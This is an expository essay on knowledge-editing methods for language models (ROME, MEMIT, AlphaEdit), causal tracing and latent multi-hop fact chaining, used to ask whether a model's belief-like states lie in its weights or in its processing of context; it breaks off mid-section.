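# Editing facts in a language model's context or in its weights: what the results show about where its beliefs are

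## Beliefs, edits and the argument from propagation

Knowledge editing means changing particular facts in a language model without retraining it from scratch. Engineers want it because models go out of date. A model trained in 2021 will keep naming Boris Johnson as the British Prime Minister unless someone corrects it. An engineer can change the model's weights, write the new fact into the prompt, or store corrections in a separate file and have software add the relevant one to the prompt when a question calls for it.

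Editing also bears on whether language models have beliefs and, if they do, where those beliefs are. In the first comparisons of editing methods, putting a fact in the prompt changed a model's answers to related questions far more reliably than writing the same fact into its weights. One could infer that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its processing of the prompt and not in its weights at all. Assessing that inference requires a rough description of how the model works, a definition of an edit, and some account of what beliefs do.

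### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard design. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's context is the text it processes in a run, including the user's question, any instructions or facts supplied to it, and whatever the model has written so far.

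A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next; a mid-sized model has several billion of them. The model computes the activations from the weights and the context each time it processes a text. If a model can name the capital of France with no hint in the prompt, that ability has to come from the weights, since nothing else carries over from one conversation to another. A fact that appears only in the prompt affects the answer through the activations, although the weights still determine how the model uses it.

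Each token in the context has its own running list of activations, called its residual stream, which passes up through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's stream into another's (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025), while feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, work on one token's stream at a time. So when a model completes "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", only attention can bring information about the United Kingdom to the final "is", where the model predicts the next token. Many researchers think of the feed-forward layers as a kind of memory, in which a certain pattern of activations calls up associated content. The best-known weight editors, ROME and MEMIT, rewrite the weights of these layers.

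### What an edit is

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object:

e = (s, r, o → o*)

Their standard example is (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). They found real changes like this one by comparing snapshots of Wikidata, an open database of facts, from April 2021 and April 2023. To check whether an edit worked, a tester turns the subject and relation into a sentence with a gap, "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is __", and looks at how the model fills it. Weight editing applies a set of edits to the original model to produce a new model with different weights. The other two methods leave the model unchanged and change its input.

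A successful edit should at least make the model fill the gap with "Rishi Sunak". It should also change the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?", which researchers call a multi-hop question because answering it takes a chain of facts. Before the edit, the answer is Carrie Johnson, because Johnson is the Prime Minister and she is his wife. After the edit, it should be Akshata Murty, Sunak's wife. The edit doesn't state this answer, but it follows from the edit and a fact the model already had, that Sunak is married to Murty. Propagation is the spread of an edit to facts that follow from it.

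Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) give a more formal version in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They represent a model's knowledge as a graph of triples and define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that the model would have to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The size of that set varies widely. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the Colosseum changes country too and the Romans presumably change language, whereas giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes few other facts. An edit should also leave unrelated facts alone. Boris Johnson's wife is the same person after Sunak becomes Prime Minister, so an editing method that made the model name Sunak's wife, Akshata Murty, as Johnson's would have failed by changing too much rather than too little.

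A model can also get a multi-hop question wrong because it lacks one of the unedited facts. If it never knew whom Sunak married, no edit about the office of Prime Minister will make it produce her name. Zhong and colleagues therefore excluded every chain containing an unedited fact that GPT-J, the six-billion-weight model they mainly tested, could not recall by itself. The remaining chains come closer to testing whether the model can combine the edited fact with the ones it already knows.

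### Why propagation bears on belief

Functionalism explains why the Akshata Murty example matters to the study of belief. On this view, a state is a belief because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes. What it is made of doesn't matter, just as a hard drive is a hard drive because of what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists several causal relations that philosophers often treat as characteristic of belief. Perception produces beliefs, beliefs combine with desires to produce intentions, and people tend to assert what they believe. The relation that matters for editing is inference. Someone who accepts Q, and accepts that if Q then P, will typically come to believe P.

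The philosopher Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, emphasized this last relation. He asked what separates beliefs from the many other information-bearing states in a mind, such as those that let a person judge at once whether a sentence is grammatical. On a simple account of that ability, the speaker's mind stores the rules of the language, yet most speakers do not believe those rules in any ordinary sense.

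He answered that people can become conscious of their beliefs but not of the stored rules, and that beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes a rule r, and believes that if r holds then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Now suppose the linguist still believes the conditional but has no opinion about r, which is only stored in the linguist's own language-processing machinery. The stored rule helps produce judgments about sentences and hardly anything else, so it does not lead the linguist to the conclusion about Chomsky.

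After an edit, a model might name Sunak when asked who the Prime Minister is, but Carrie Johnson when asked who the Prime Minister's wife is. The edit has given the model a new output for one family of questions. In Stich's terms, the new state looks more like the stored rule than like the linguist's opinion.

It is unclear how much propagation to require of a belief. Stich himself noted that people do not draw every inference open to them, and philosophers disagree about how far a change of mind spreads. If beliefs are structured like a map, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, then moving a mountain north automatically changes its distance from everything else. If they are more like sentences, the believer has to infer the other changes and may never make some of them. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, also describe theories on which a mind keeps its beliefs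 in separate fragments, so that updating one need not change even those closely related to it logically. On any of these views a belief can sometimes fail to propagate, but a general inability to enter into inferences would count against calling a state a belief.

Another version of the demand concerns what ought to happen rather than what does. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues observe in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a weight edit is done to a model from outside. The model has not weighed any evidence, so it makes little sense to ask whether it changed its mind reasonably. They argue that the resulting state is still open to criticism, because any norms of coherence that apply to a model apply however it came by its present beliefs. In their view, such norms do apply to models that developers have tuned for truthfulness, but need not apply to models trained only to predict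 text. On this reading, an edited model that pairs Prime Minister Sunak with Carrie Johnson has inconsistent beliefs, whereas on the functional reading it may not have the belief about Sunak at all.

### The test comes to model editing

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) brought the two subjects together in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, which Cohen and colleagues later cited as a forerunner. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of raccoons, they held that one may as well speak of beliefs where the logic of belief helps to predict behaviour. They took a list of properties of belief from later philosophical work and turned them into measurements. These properties, which all come in degrees, include sensitivity to new information and some kind of logical consistency.

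The important measure here is update success on entailed data. Suppose a model marks the claim "A viper is a vertebrate" as false, and an editor changes the weights until the model marks it true. The tester then checks whether the model also marks "A viper has a brain" as true, since that follows from the first claim. The tester can also check that the edit hasn't changed the model's answer on a neutral claim, such as "A viper is venomous".

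The edits carried over only partly to entailed claims. With the best editing method, models judged the entailed claim correctly 75.5 per cent of the time after a single edit, compared with 58.3 per cent before it and 50 per cent expected from guessing. After ten edits in a row, accuracy on entailed claims fell to about 61 per cent with ordinary gradient descent, the standard training procedure, and to about 50 per cent with a purpose-built editor, even though both methods still changed every targeted claim.

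Unedited models were also inconsistent. When a model accepted the first claim of a pair, it got the entailed claim right about 86 per cent of the time. Models did much worse on the contrapositive. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but models followed this pattern in only 16.5 per cent of cases. Hase and colleagues also drew "belief graphs" by flipping the model's verdict on one claim after another and recording which other verdicts changed. Many did, but the researchers could see no reason why one claim was connected to another and not to a third. An edit can therefore spread widely through a model without following logical connections, so a test of propagation has to check whether the right verdicts changed, not just whether any did.

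They concluded that their models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. Those models were tiny by current standards, at roughly 100 million weights, and later work rates larger ones higher. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, found that larger models pass belief-consistency checks more often. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs, used it to predict responses to new prompts, and found that this description fits highly capable models well. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies four criteria from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) to models' internal activations, and rates large models strong on tracking truth but only moderate on coherence. The 2021 scores are therefore a poor guide to how consistent a current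 model is. They also don't show how well a current model absorbs an edit, because a model might be coherent in what it learned and still absorb a targeted edit poorly.

In their 2021 paper, Hase and colleagues mentioned that another group had corrected a model's answers by adding relevant facts to its input. They noted as a drawback that, with the weights unchanged, the correction could not affect any other input to which it might be relevant. That is true, and it is a reason to prefer weight editing. But in comparisons two years later, facts added to the input propagated better than edits to the weights.

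### The argument

The inference from those comparisons to a claim about belief can be set out as follows.

1. Belief-like states are those that feed inference.
2. Facts stated in the context feed inference.
3. Facts edited into the weights do not feed inference.
4. So belief-like states are in inference over context, and not in the stored weights.

We use the term "belief-like" because many people think that only a creature with a mind can believe anything. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests working with a broader class of attitudes to avoid that dispute. A belief-like state functions at least partly as a belief does, whether or not it is a belief in the full sense.

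Premise 1 is conceptual. No experiment on a language model could establish it, because it defines what the experiments test for. It is also more specific than functionalism, because it treats inference, one of several things that beliefs do, as decisive. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism can't be applied to artificial systems until someone specifies which role counts. Language-based systems can qualify if the role consists of dispositions to behave and think in certain ways, but they may not if it comes from an empirical theory of human cognition, because they are built so differently from humans.

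Premises 2 and 3 are empirical claims of degree, supported mainly by two results. Zhong and colleagues found that weight-edited models recalled new facts but missed most of the consequences, and Cohen and colleagues got their best scores by putting the new fact in the prompt. Chalmers describes weight editing as in effect editing a system's beliefs. He is interested in how such an edit propagates, as when a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome advises a visitor to fly to Rome.

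The conclusion depends on two more assumptions. The first, a conceptual one, is that a belief is located wherever the material for inference comes from. A philosopher who distinguishes stored beliefs from occurrent ones, those active in present thought, may want to know which kind is meant. The second, an empirical one, is that facts edited into the weights behave like facts learned in ordinary training. The argument needs this because premise 3 concerns only edited facts, whereas the conclusion covers everything in the weights, including the far greater number of facts learned in training. If the assumption holds, the failures seen after an edit about Sunak would also occur with the capital of France.

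## How weight editors rewrite a fact

Premise 3 of the argument, that models do not draw inferences from facts edited into their weights, depends on tests of a few editing methods. One is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME changes a single matrix in a single layer, using a formula short enough to work through by hand. The formula alone explains several of the failures that testers later found.

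### A layer as a store of keys and values

An MLP layer first uses a matrix and a nonlinear function to turn the activations at a token into a long vector. A second matrix, W, then turns that vector into the layer's output, which the model adds to the token's residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of pairs, each consisting of an input vector, called the key k, and an output vector, called the value v. W holds a pair if Wk is close to v, and it can hold many pairs if their keys do not overlap too much. In a sentence about the Space Needle, the key would identify the building and the value would carry facts about it, such as that it is in Seattle.

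To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key, a value and a way of making W pair them.

To get the key, k*, the editor runs the model on short texts that end in the subject, "Space Needle", and reads the vector that enters W at the last token of the name. It averages this vector over about 50 random openings so that the key depends less on the preceding words. The editor uses the last token because, in most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that an earlier token of the name can't attend to the rest of it, and no token of the name can attend to a relation that comes later. The key at "Needle" is therefore the same in "The Space Needle is located in" as in "The Space Needle was designed by", so it identifies only the subject.

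The editor finds the value, v*, by optimisation. With all the weights fixed, it replaces the layer's output at "Needle" with a trial vector and measures the probability the model gives to "Paris" as the next word after "The Space Needle is located in". Gradient descent adjusts the vector until that probability is high. The objective also penalises any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model doesn't start describing the subject as a different kind of thing. The objective has no term for other facts that the new location implies, such as which country the building is now in.

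Only the final step changes any weights. ROME looks for a new matrix W' that returns v* for k* exactly and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old outputs. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and its solution is:

W' = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The vector v* − Wk* is the difference between the output the editor wants and the output W gives now. C is the matrix KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use, so it measures how much those keys lie along each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text because nobody has a list of a model's keys. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

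### A two-dimensional example

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show what the update does. Let C be the identity matrix, write each matrix row by row, and take:

W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], k* = (1, 0), v* = (0, 3)

Before the edit, Wk* is (2, 0), so the gap is (−2, 3). C⁻¹k* is just (1, 0), which makes the denominator 1 and L equal to (−2, 3). The column L times the row (1, 0) is [[−2, 0], [3, 0]], and adding this to W gives:

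W' = [[0, 0], [3, 1]]

The new matrix returns (0, 3) for k*, as it should. For the key (0, 1) it returns (0, 1), exactly as W did.

Keys that lie between these two receive part of the edit. The output for any key k changes by the gap multiplied by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, a ratio that measures k's overlap with k*. The ratio is 1 for k* itself and 0 for (0, 1). For the key (0.9, 0.1) it is 0.9, so the output moves from (1.8, 0.1) to (0, 2.8), close to the new value.

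This is why a ROME edit usually works on paraphrases. "Where is the Space Needle?" contains the same name, so the model produces a similar key at "Needle" and most of the edit's effect carries over. Meng and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, their data set of deliberately false facts. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, preferred the new answer to the old one on 96.4 per cent of paraphrased prompts. It still preferred the true answer on 75.4 per cent of prompts about similar but unedited subjects, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. When ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was used instead of ROME, the figure for unedited subjects fell to 40.4 per cent.

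Edits carry over to paraphrases less well when they are made at a later layer. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, asked GPT-J rephrased questions about edited facts. Accuracy was 92.5 per cent after edits at layer 5 but 31.7 per cent after edits at layer 20. They suggest that in higher layers a rephrased prompt may produce a key too unlike k* to trigger the edit.

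Overlap can also do damage, since a key of (0.9, 0.1) might belong to another building. In real models, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* that an edit tends to disturb facts whose internal representations resemble the edited one, whether or not the facts are logically connected. ROME uses the matrix C to limit this damage by making its changes mostly in directions that few other facts use. Suppose k* were (1, 1). With C as the identity, the key (0, 1) would receive half of the change. If existing keys occupied the second direction a hundred times more heavily than the first, C would be [[1, 0], [0, 100]] and the same key would receive only about 1 per cent.

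An edit has no effect on a question that never produces a key like k*. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME's edits are directional, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". When the model processes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", the name "Space Needle" has not yet appeared, and the key at "Seattle" belongs to another subject. An edited model can therefore place the Space Needle in Paris and still give it as Seattle's landmark. A 2022 analysis by Thibodeau, cited by He and colleagues, found that ROME edits may also fail to carry over to a synonym, as one would expect if a different word produces a different key. A question about "the tallest building in the world" does not name the Burj Khalifa, so an edit to the Burj Khalifa's country can affect the answer only if the model retrieves the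 name internally before the edited layer.

These misses occur because the update attaches a new value to one key. They could occur even in a model that draws inferences perfectly well from what it learned in training.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁, puts the corresponding gaps in a matrix R, and solves for all of them at once:

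Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to W, and C₀ has the same role as C but is multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old pairs count relative to the new ones. The formula balances old and new pairs without requiring an exact match. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity, it would move the output for k* only halfway, from (2, 0) to (1, 1.5).

MEMIT makes up for this by spreading each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first calculates what the activations at the subject's last token should be at layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time with MEMIT and 21.0 per cent with ROME applied 10,000 times in a row.

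AlphaEdit addresses the damage that builds up over many rounds of editing. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of facts to preserve in a matrix K₀, using 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as a sample. They then multiply the change Δ by a projection matrix P, which removes every component that would act on those keys. Since ΔPK₀ = 0, it follows that:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer's outputs for the preserved keys stay exactly the same. If (0, 1) is the only key to preserve, P is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and an edit at (1, 1) leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged instead of changing it by 1 per cent. In a real model, the sampled keys have at least a small component in almost every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is no more than 0.01, which makes the protection approximate.

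This kind of protection does not help an edit propagate to related facts and may hinder it, because the preserved sample can include facts that should change. If an edit moves Rome to France and the model has a separate entry for the Colosseum's country, AlphaEdit may well leave that entry unchanged. The new country would then appear only if later layers computed it from the edited fact about Rome.

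### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues had a reason for editing the middle layers at the subject's last token. They had used a method called causal tracing to find out which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. It compares three runs of the model on one prompt:

- In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
- In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the subject's tokens at the start, and the model usually loses the answer.
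- In the restoration run, they add the noise again but copy one activation vector, at one token and one layer, from the clean run.

If restoring a single vector in the corrupted run makes "Seattle" probable again, that vector contained information the answer depends on. The vector's effect is the probability of the right answer with the vector restored minus its probability in the corrupted run.

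Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the output of MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the output of attention layers recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject when they process its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. ROME was partly a test of this account. Its edits carried over to paraphrases best when made in the region identified by tracing, with a peak at layer 18, and they took this as confirmation.

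That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether its result held for individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is located, and that is the best place to edit it, then editing at layer 17 should work better for facts that trace to layer 17 than for facts that trace elsewhere. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one at nine layers, one layer at a time. Many traced to layers outside those that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, including layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. They mainly measured success by how much an edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

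Tracing was almost no help in predicting whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful on facts with a stronger tracing effect there.

ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also ran harder comparisons, with four editing methods and several versions of the task, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 per cent. The experiments covered short factual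 prompts and models of up to six billion weights, so larger models might behave differently.

Hase and colleagues still see some value in causal tracing. It shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, and it helped to identify the subject's last token as important. Which weights to change to get a different answer is a separate question. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers, and that many layers could store a given fact even though only some do.

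An edit at layer 6 can therefore succeed on a fact that tracing locates at layer 17, so its success does not show that layer 6 held the fact. A failed edit is just as hard to interpret. If the answer to a follow-up question stays the same, the model may not use facts in its weights to make inferences, or the edit may have overridden the old fact on one route through the model but not on the others. The argument about belief depends on the first explanation, but propagation scores alone cannot rule out the second.

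### Shortcut or change of knowledge

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks more directly at what an edit leaves behind. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say, for example, that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, and then gave them the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had taken in the new fact should not answer "English". They also asked whether the edited statement was true or false. They tested nine editors, making 2,000 edits on each data set. These are the results for MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

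| Data set | New answer to the plain prompt | New answer to the negated prompt | Accuracy on the true-or-false question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 37.3 |
| ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 48.8 |
| MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 14.9 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 13.6 |

Liu and colleagues infer that the editors rely on shortcuts, linking a name to a word regardless of the rest of the sentence. The negation results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the main comparison includes no unedited model, so the failures could reflect a general weakness with "not" rather than damage from editing. The failures are also much rarer on Wiki-Counterfact. The true-or-false results seem to be stronger evidence. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so scores far below that suggest that the models often still rejected the statement they had just learned to complete.

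ROME's choice of key helps explain the trouble with negation. "Darrieux" comes before both "is" and "is not", so the edited layer receives the same key and returns the same value either way. Only the way later layers use v* can make the output depend on the rest of the sentence, but ROME optimises v* only to produce the new answer to one prompt.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Path Alignment*, traced a related fault to that optimisation. After an edit making Lionel Messi a German citizen, a model may also get his family relations wrong. They describe the fault as a "subject-dominant shortcut", in which the new answer depends on the subject and hardly at all on the relation:

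P(o* | s, r) ≈ P(o* | s)

In 100 edits to each of two models, the causal contribution of the subject's last token rose far more than that of the relation's last token. The proposed remedy changes how the editor chooses v*. It first finds an activation at the relation's last token that leads to the new answer, then looks for a value at the subject that reproduces this activation. The edited models became much better at telling one relation from another. The editor still wrote the new fact into the same kind of matrix, so at least part of the original fault came from the choice of value rather than from storing facts in weights.

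Other experiments suggest that the old fact survives the edit. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for weights that all ROME and MEMIT edits depend on. They trained a single binary mask, which switches off some entries of an edited matrix, to restore the original answers after up to 3,000 different edits. In GPT-2 XL, switching off 10 per cent of the edited layer's weights made the original answer more probable than the new one in 82 per cent of ROME edits that the mask had not been trained on. Across both methods and three models, the figure ranged from 68 to 82 per cent. The mask contained no information about these facts, so the old answers must have survived in the remaining weights. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

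Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much as normal to the answer, and attention in later layers then gave that contribution the most weight. The later MLP layers behaved much as before. In the Llama model they studied, the edited layer's signal was only modestly stronger than normal, and the surge in attention came later. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, likewise found that some attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) in the later layers of edited models still carry the original answer.

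Heavy reliance on attention does not in itself mark an edit as fake, though. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compares ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning with IKE, a method that puts the new fact in the prompt. Under all of them, attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, and the middle layers suppressed the old one. Confidence may be a better sign. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), a model gave facts edited in by ROME a probability above 99 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for facts it had learned in training, yet further training disturbed the edited facts more. It is therefore doubtful that edited facts are representative of what the weights contain.

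If the old fact survives the edit, a failure to propagate may have a different explanation. The edited model that says Sunak is Prime Minister, but that the Prime Minister's wife is Carrie Johnson, may have stored her name separately as the answer to questions about the Prime Minister's wife. But it may also be inferring her name from the old fact about Boris Johnson. In that case, the model still uses a fact in its weights for inference, and the edit has failed to replace that fact.

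## Drawing consequences from facts already in the weights

Researchers can test whether an unedited model uses the facts in its weights for inference. They ask it a multi-hop question about facts it learned in training, leave those facts out of the prompt, and require an immediate answer with no written steps. This test is a control for the editing experiments. If a model can combine facts it learned in training but not edited facts, the failure is evidence against the edit. If it can combine neither, the problem seems to lie in the weights themselves.

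### Two lookups in one pass

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon, the middle entity in this chain, does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to recover his name from its weights, hold it in its activations, and use it as the subject of a second lookup.

The order of the layers limits how this can work. A text passes through the layers once, from bottom to top, and each layer works only on what the layers below it have produced. If the model first identifies Lennon at layer 9, layers 10 and above can look up his wife. But if the weights that link Lennon to Ono are all in layer 6, the model can't use them, because the text has already passed that layer.

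Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this sequence in six models with 6.9 to 70 billion weights. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer without taking both steps, such as when it still said "Yoko Ono" after being given only "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". For each model, they compared a few hundred queries that it answered correctly with a few hundred that it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

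To find out what an activation vector represented, the researchers copied it into a second prompt designed to make the model name and describe whatever the vector stood for. Vectors from the token "Imagine" and the corresponding tokens in other queries produced the middle entity in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, mostly in early layers. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the middle entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and the final answer first appeared at the end of the prompt at layer 13.5. When the model answered wrongly, both appeared later, at layers 11.9 and 17.2.

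Biran and colleagues then tried to repair the failures. They took a vector from a later layer, put it back at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This lets the earlier layers process the token again after the model has identified Lennon, without adding outside information. In 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The researchers tried every pair and counted any success, so these figures show how many failures such a repair could fix, not how accurate a usable method would be. With hundreds of pairs to try, some of the successes may be due to luck.

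Longer chains fit the sequence less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same method of reading activations to questions of up to four hops. With two hops, the middle entity became readable before the final answer. With four, the final answer was readable at the end of the prompt in Llama 3 8B from layer 4.2 on average, before the first middle entity was readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. The researchers suggest that early layers call up many loosely associated entities at once and that attention in later layers selects among them. A correct answer to a four-hop question is therefore weaker evidence of step-by-step inference than a correct answer to a two-hop one.

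### Replacing Texas with California

Reading Lennon's name from an activation doesn't show that the model used it to find his wife. A stronger test is to change the middle entity and see whether the answer changes with it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The researchers broke its activations down into features, components that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and found a group of them for Texas. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found a corresponding group for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

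The prompt in the altered run still mentioned Dallas, and nothing in it linked California to Sacramento. The model must have retrieved that link from its weights, using the substituted state for the lookup. In effect, the researchers had changed which state Dallas is in for a single run, and the model answered with the new state's capital.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, in which "Dallas" promotes "Austin" directly. They report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes they selected. The experiment shows that a model can chain two facts from its weights, but not how often it does so.

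Later work on Claude models suggests that such intermediate states matter well beyond geography. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies a small set of representations for words that a model is ready to say but may never say. When these are suppressed, the model still writes fluently and makes many automatic inferences, but it does poorly at more complex reasoning that it does not write down.

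### How often silent chaining works

The newest measurements come from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), which tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 213 two-hop questions from MQuAKE. Using only what they had learned in training, and without writing any steps, these models answered 51 to 54 per cent correctly. A 14-billion-weight model reached 61 per cent. Some of the errors occurred because the smaller models had learned only 86 to 91 per cent of the second of the two facts each question required.

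Liu and colleagues counted only questions for which the model already had every fact in the chain, which excludes errors caused by missing facts. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59 per cent of the two-hop questions and 41 per cent of the four-hop ones. The older GPT-J scored 44 and 19 per cent, consistent with the 40.5 per cent that Zhong and colleagues recorded for it on multi-hop questions before any editing. The leading models of late 2026 are far larger than either and may do better.

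These figures could also be too high. A model's training data may state that Yoko Ono was married to the performer of "Imagine", in which case the model can recall the answer without combining facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with the two statements always in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to combine the facts. They then tested the models on another 243 pairs whose two-hop questions were not in the training data.

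The models learned the single facts perfectly, but they did no better than chance on the test questions when they had to answer without writing out the steps. When they could write out the steps, they answered well. Writing helps because it puts "Hay" in the context, so the second lookup can start from the bottom layer with the name as an ordinary token. Both facts still come from the weights, since the prompt states neither.

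Models did chain facts silently when one of the facts was real. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked it who created her favourite programming language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model correctly answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions, although it knew roughly 65 per cent of the second facts. No document could have contained these answers, so the model must have combined a new fact with an old one.

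A model's ability to combine facts it has learned seems to depend heavily on its training text. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models could answer 97 per cent of questions about single facts but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy for those people to as much as 76 per cent, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2 per cent. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Their largest model had 774 million weights. They leave open whether ordinary text, which often mentions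 related facts together, provides the exposure that their biographies lacked.

### A name to say and an entity to look up

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the order of the layers was the whole problem by putting the facts in the right order. They trained the first fact of each pair only into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second only into layers 12 to 24. Silent accuracy stayed near chance. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would already be in the right order, so order alone could not explain a score near zero.

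They suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce a state that makes it say "Hay", but that this state may not be in a form the model can use to look up where Hay was born.

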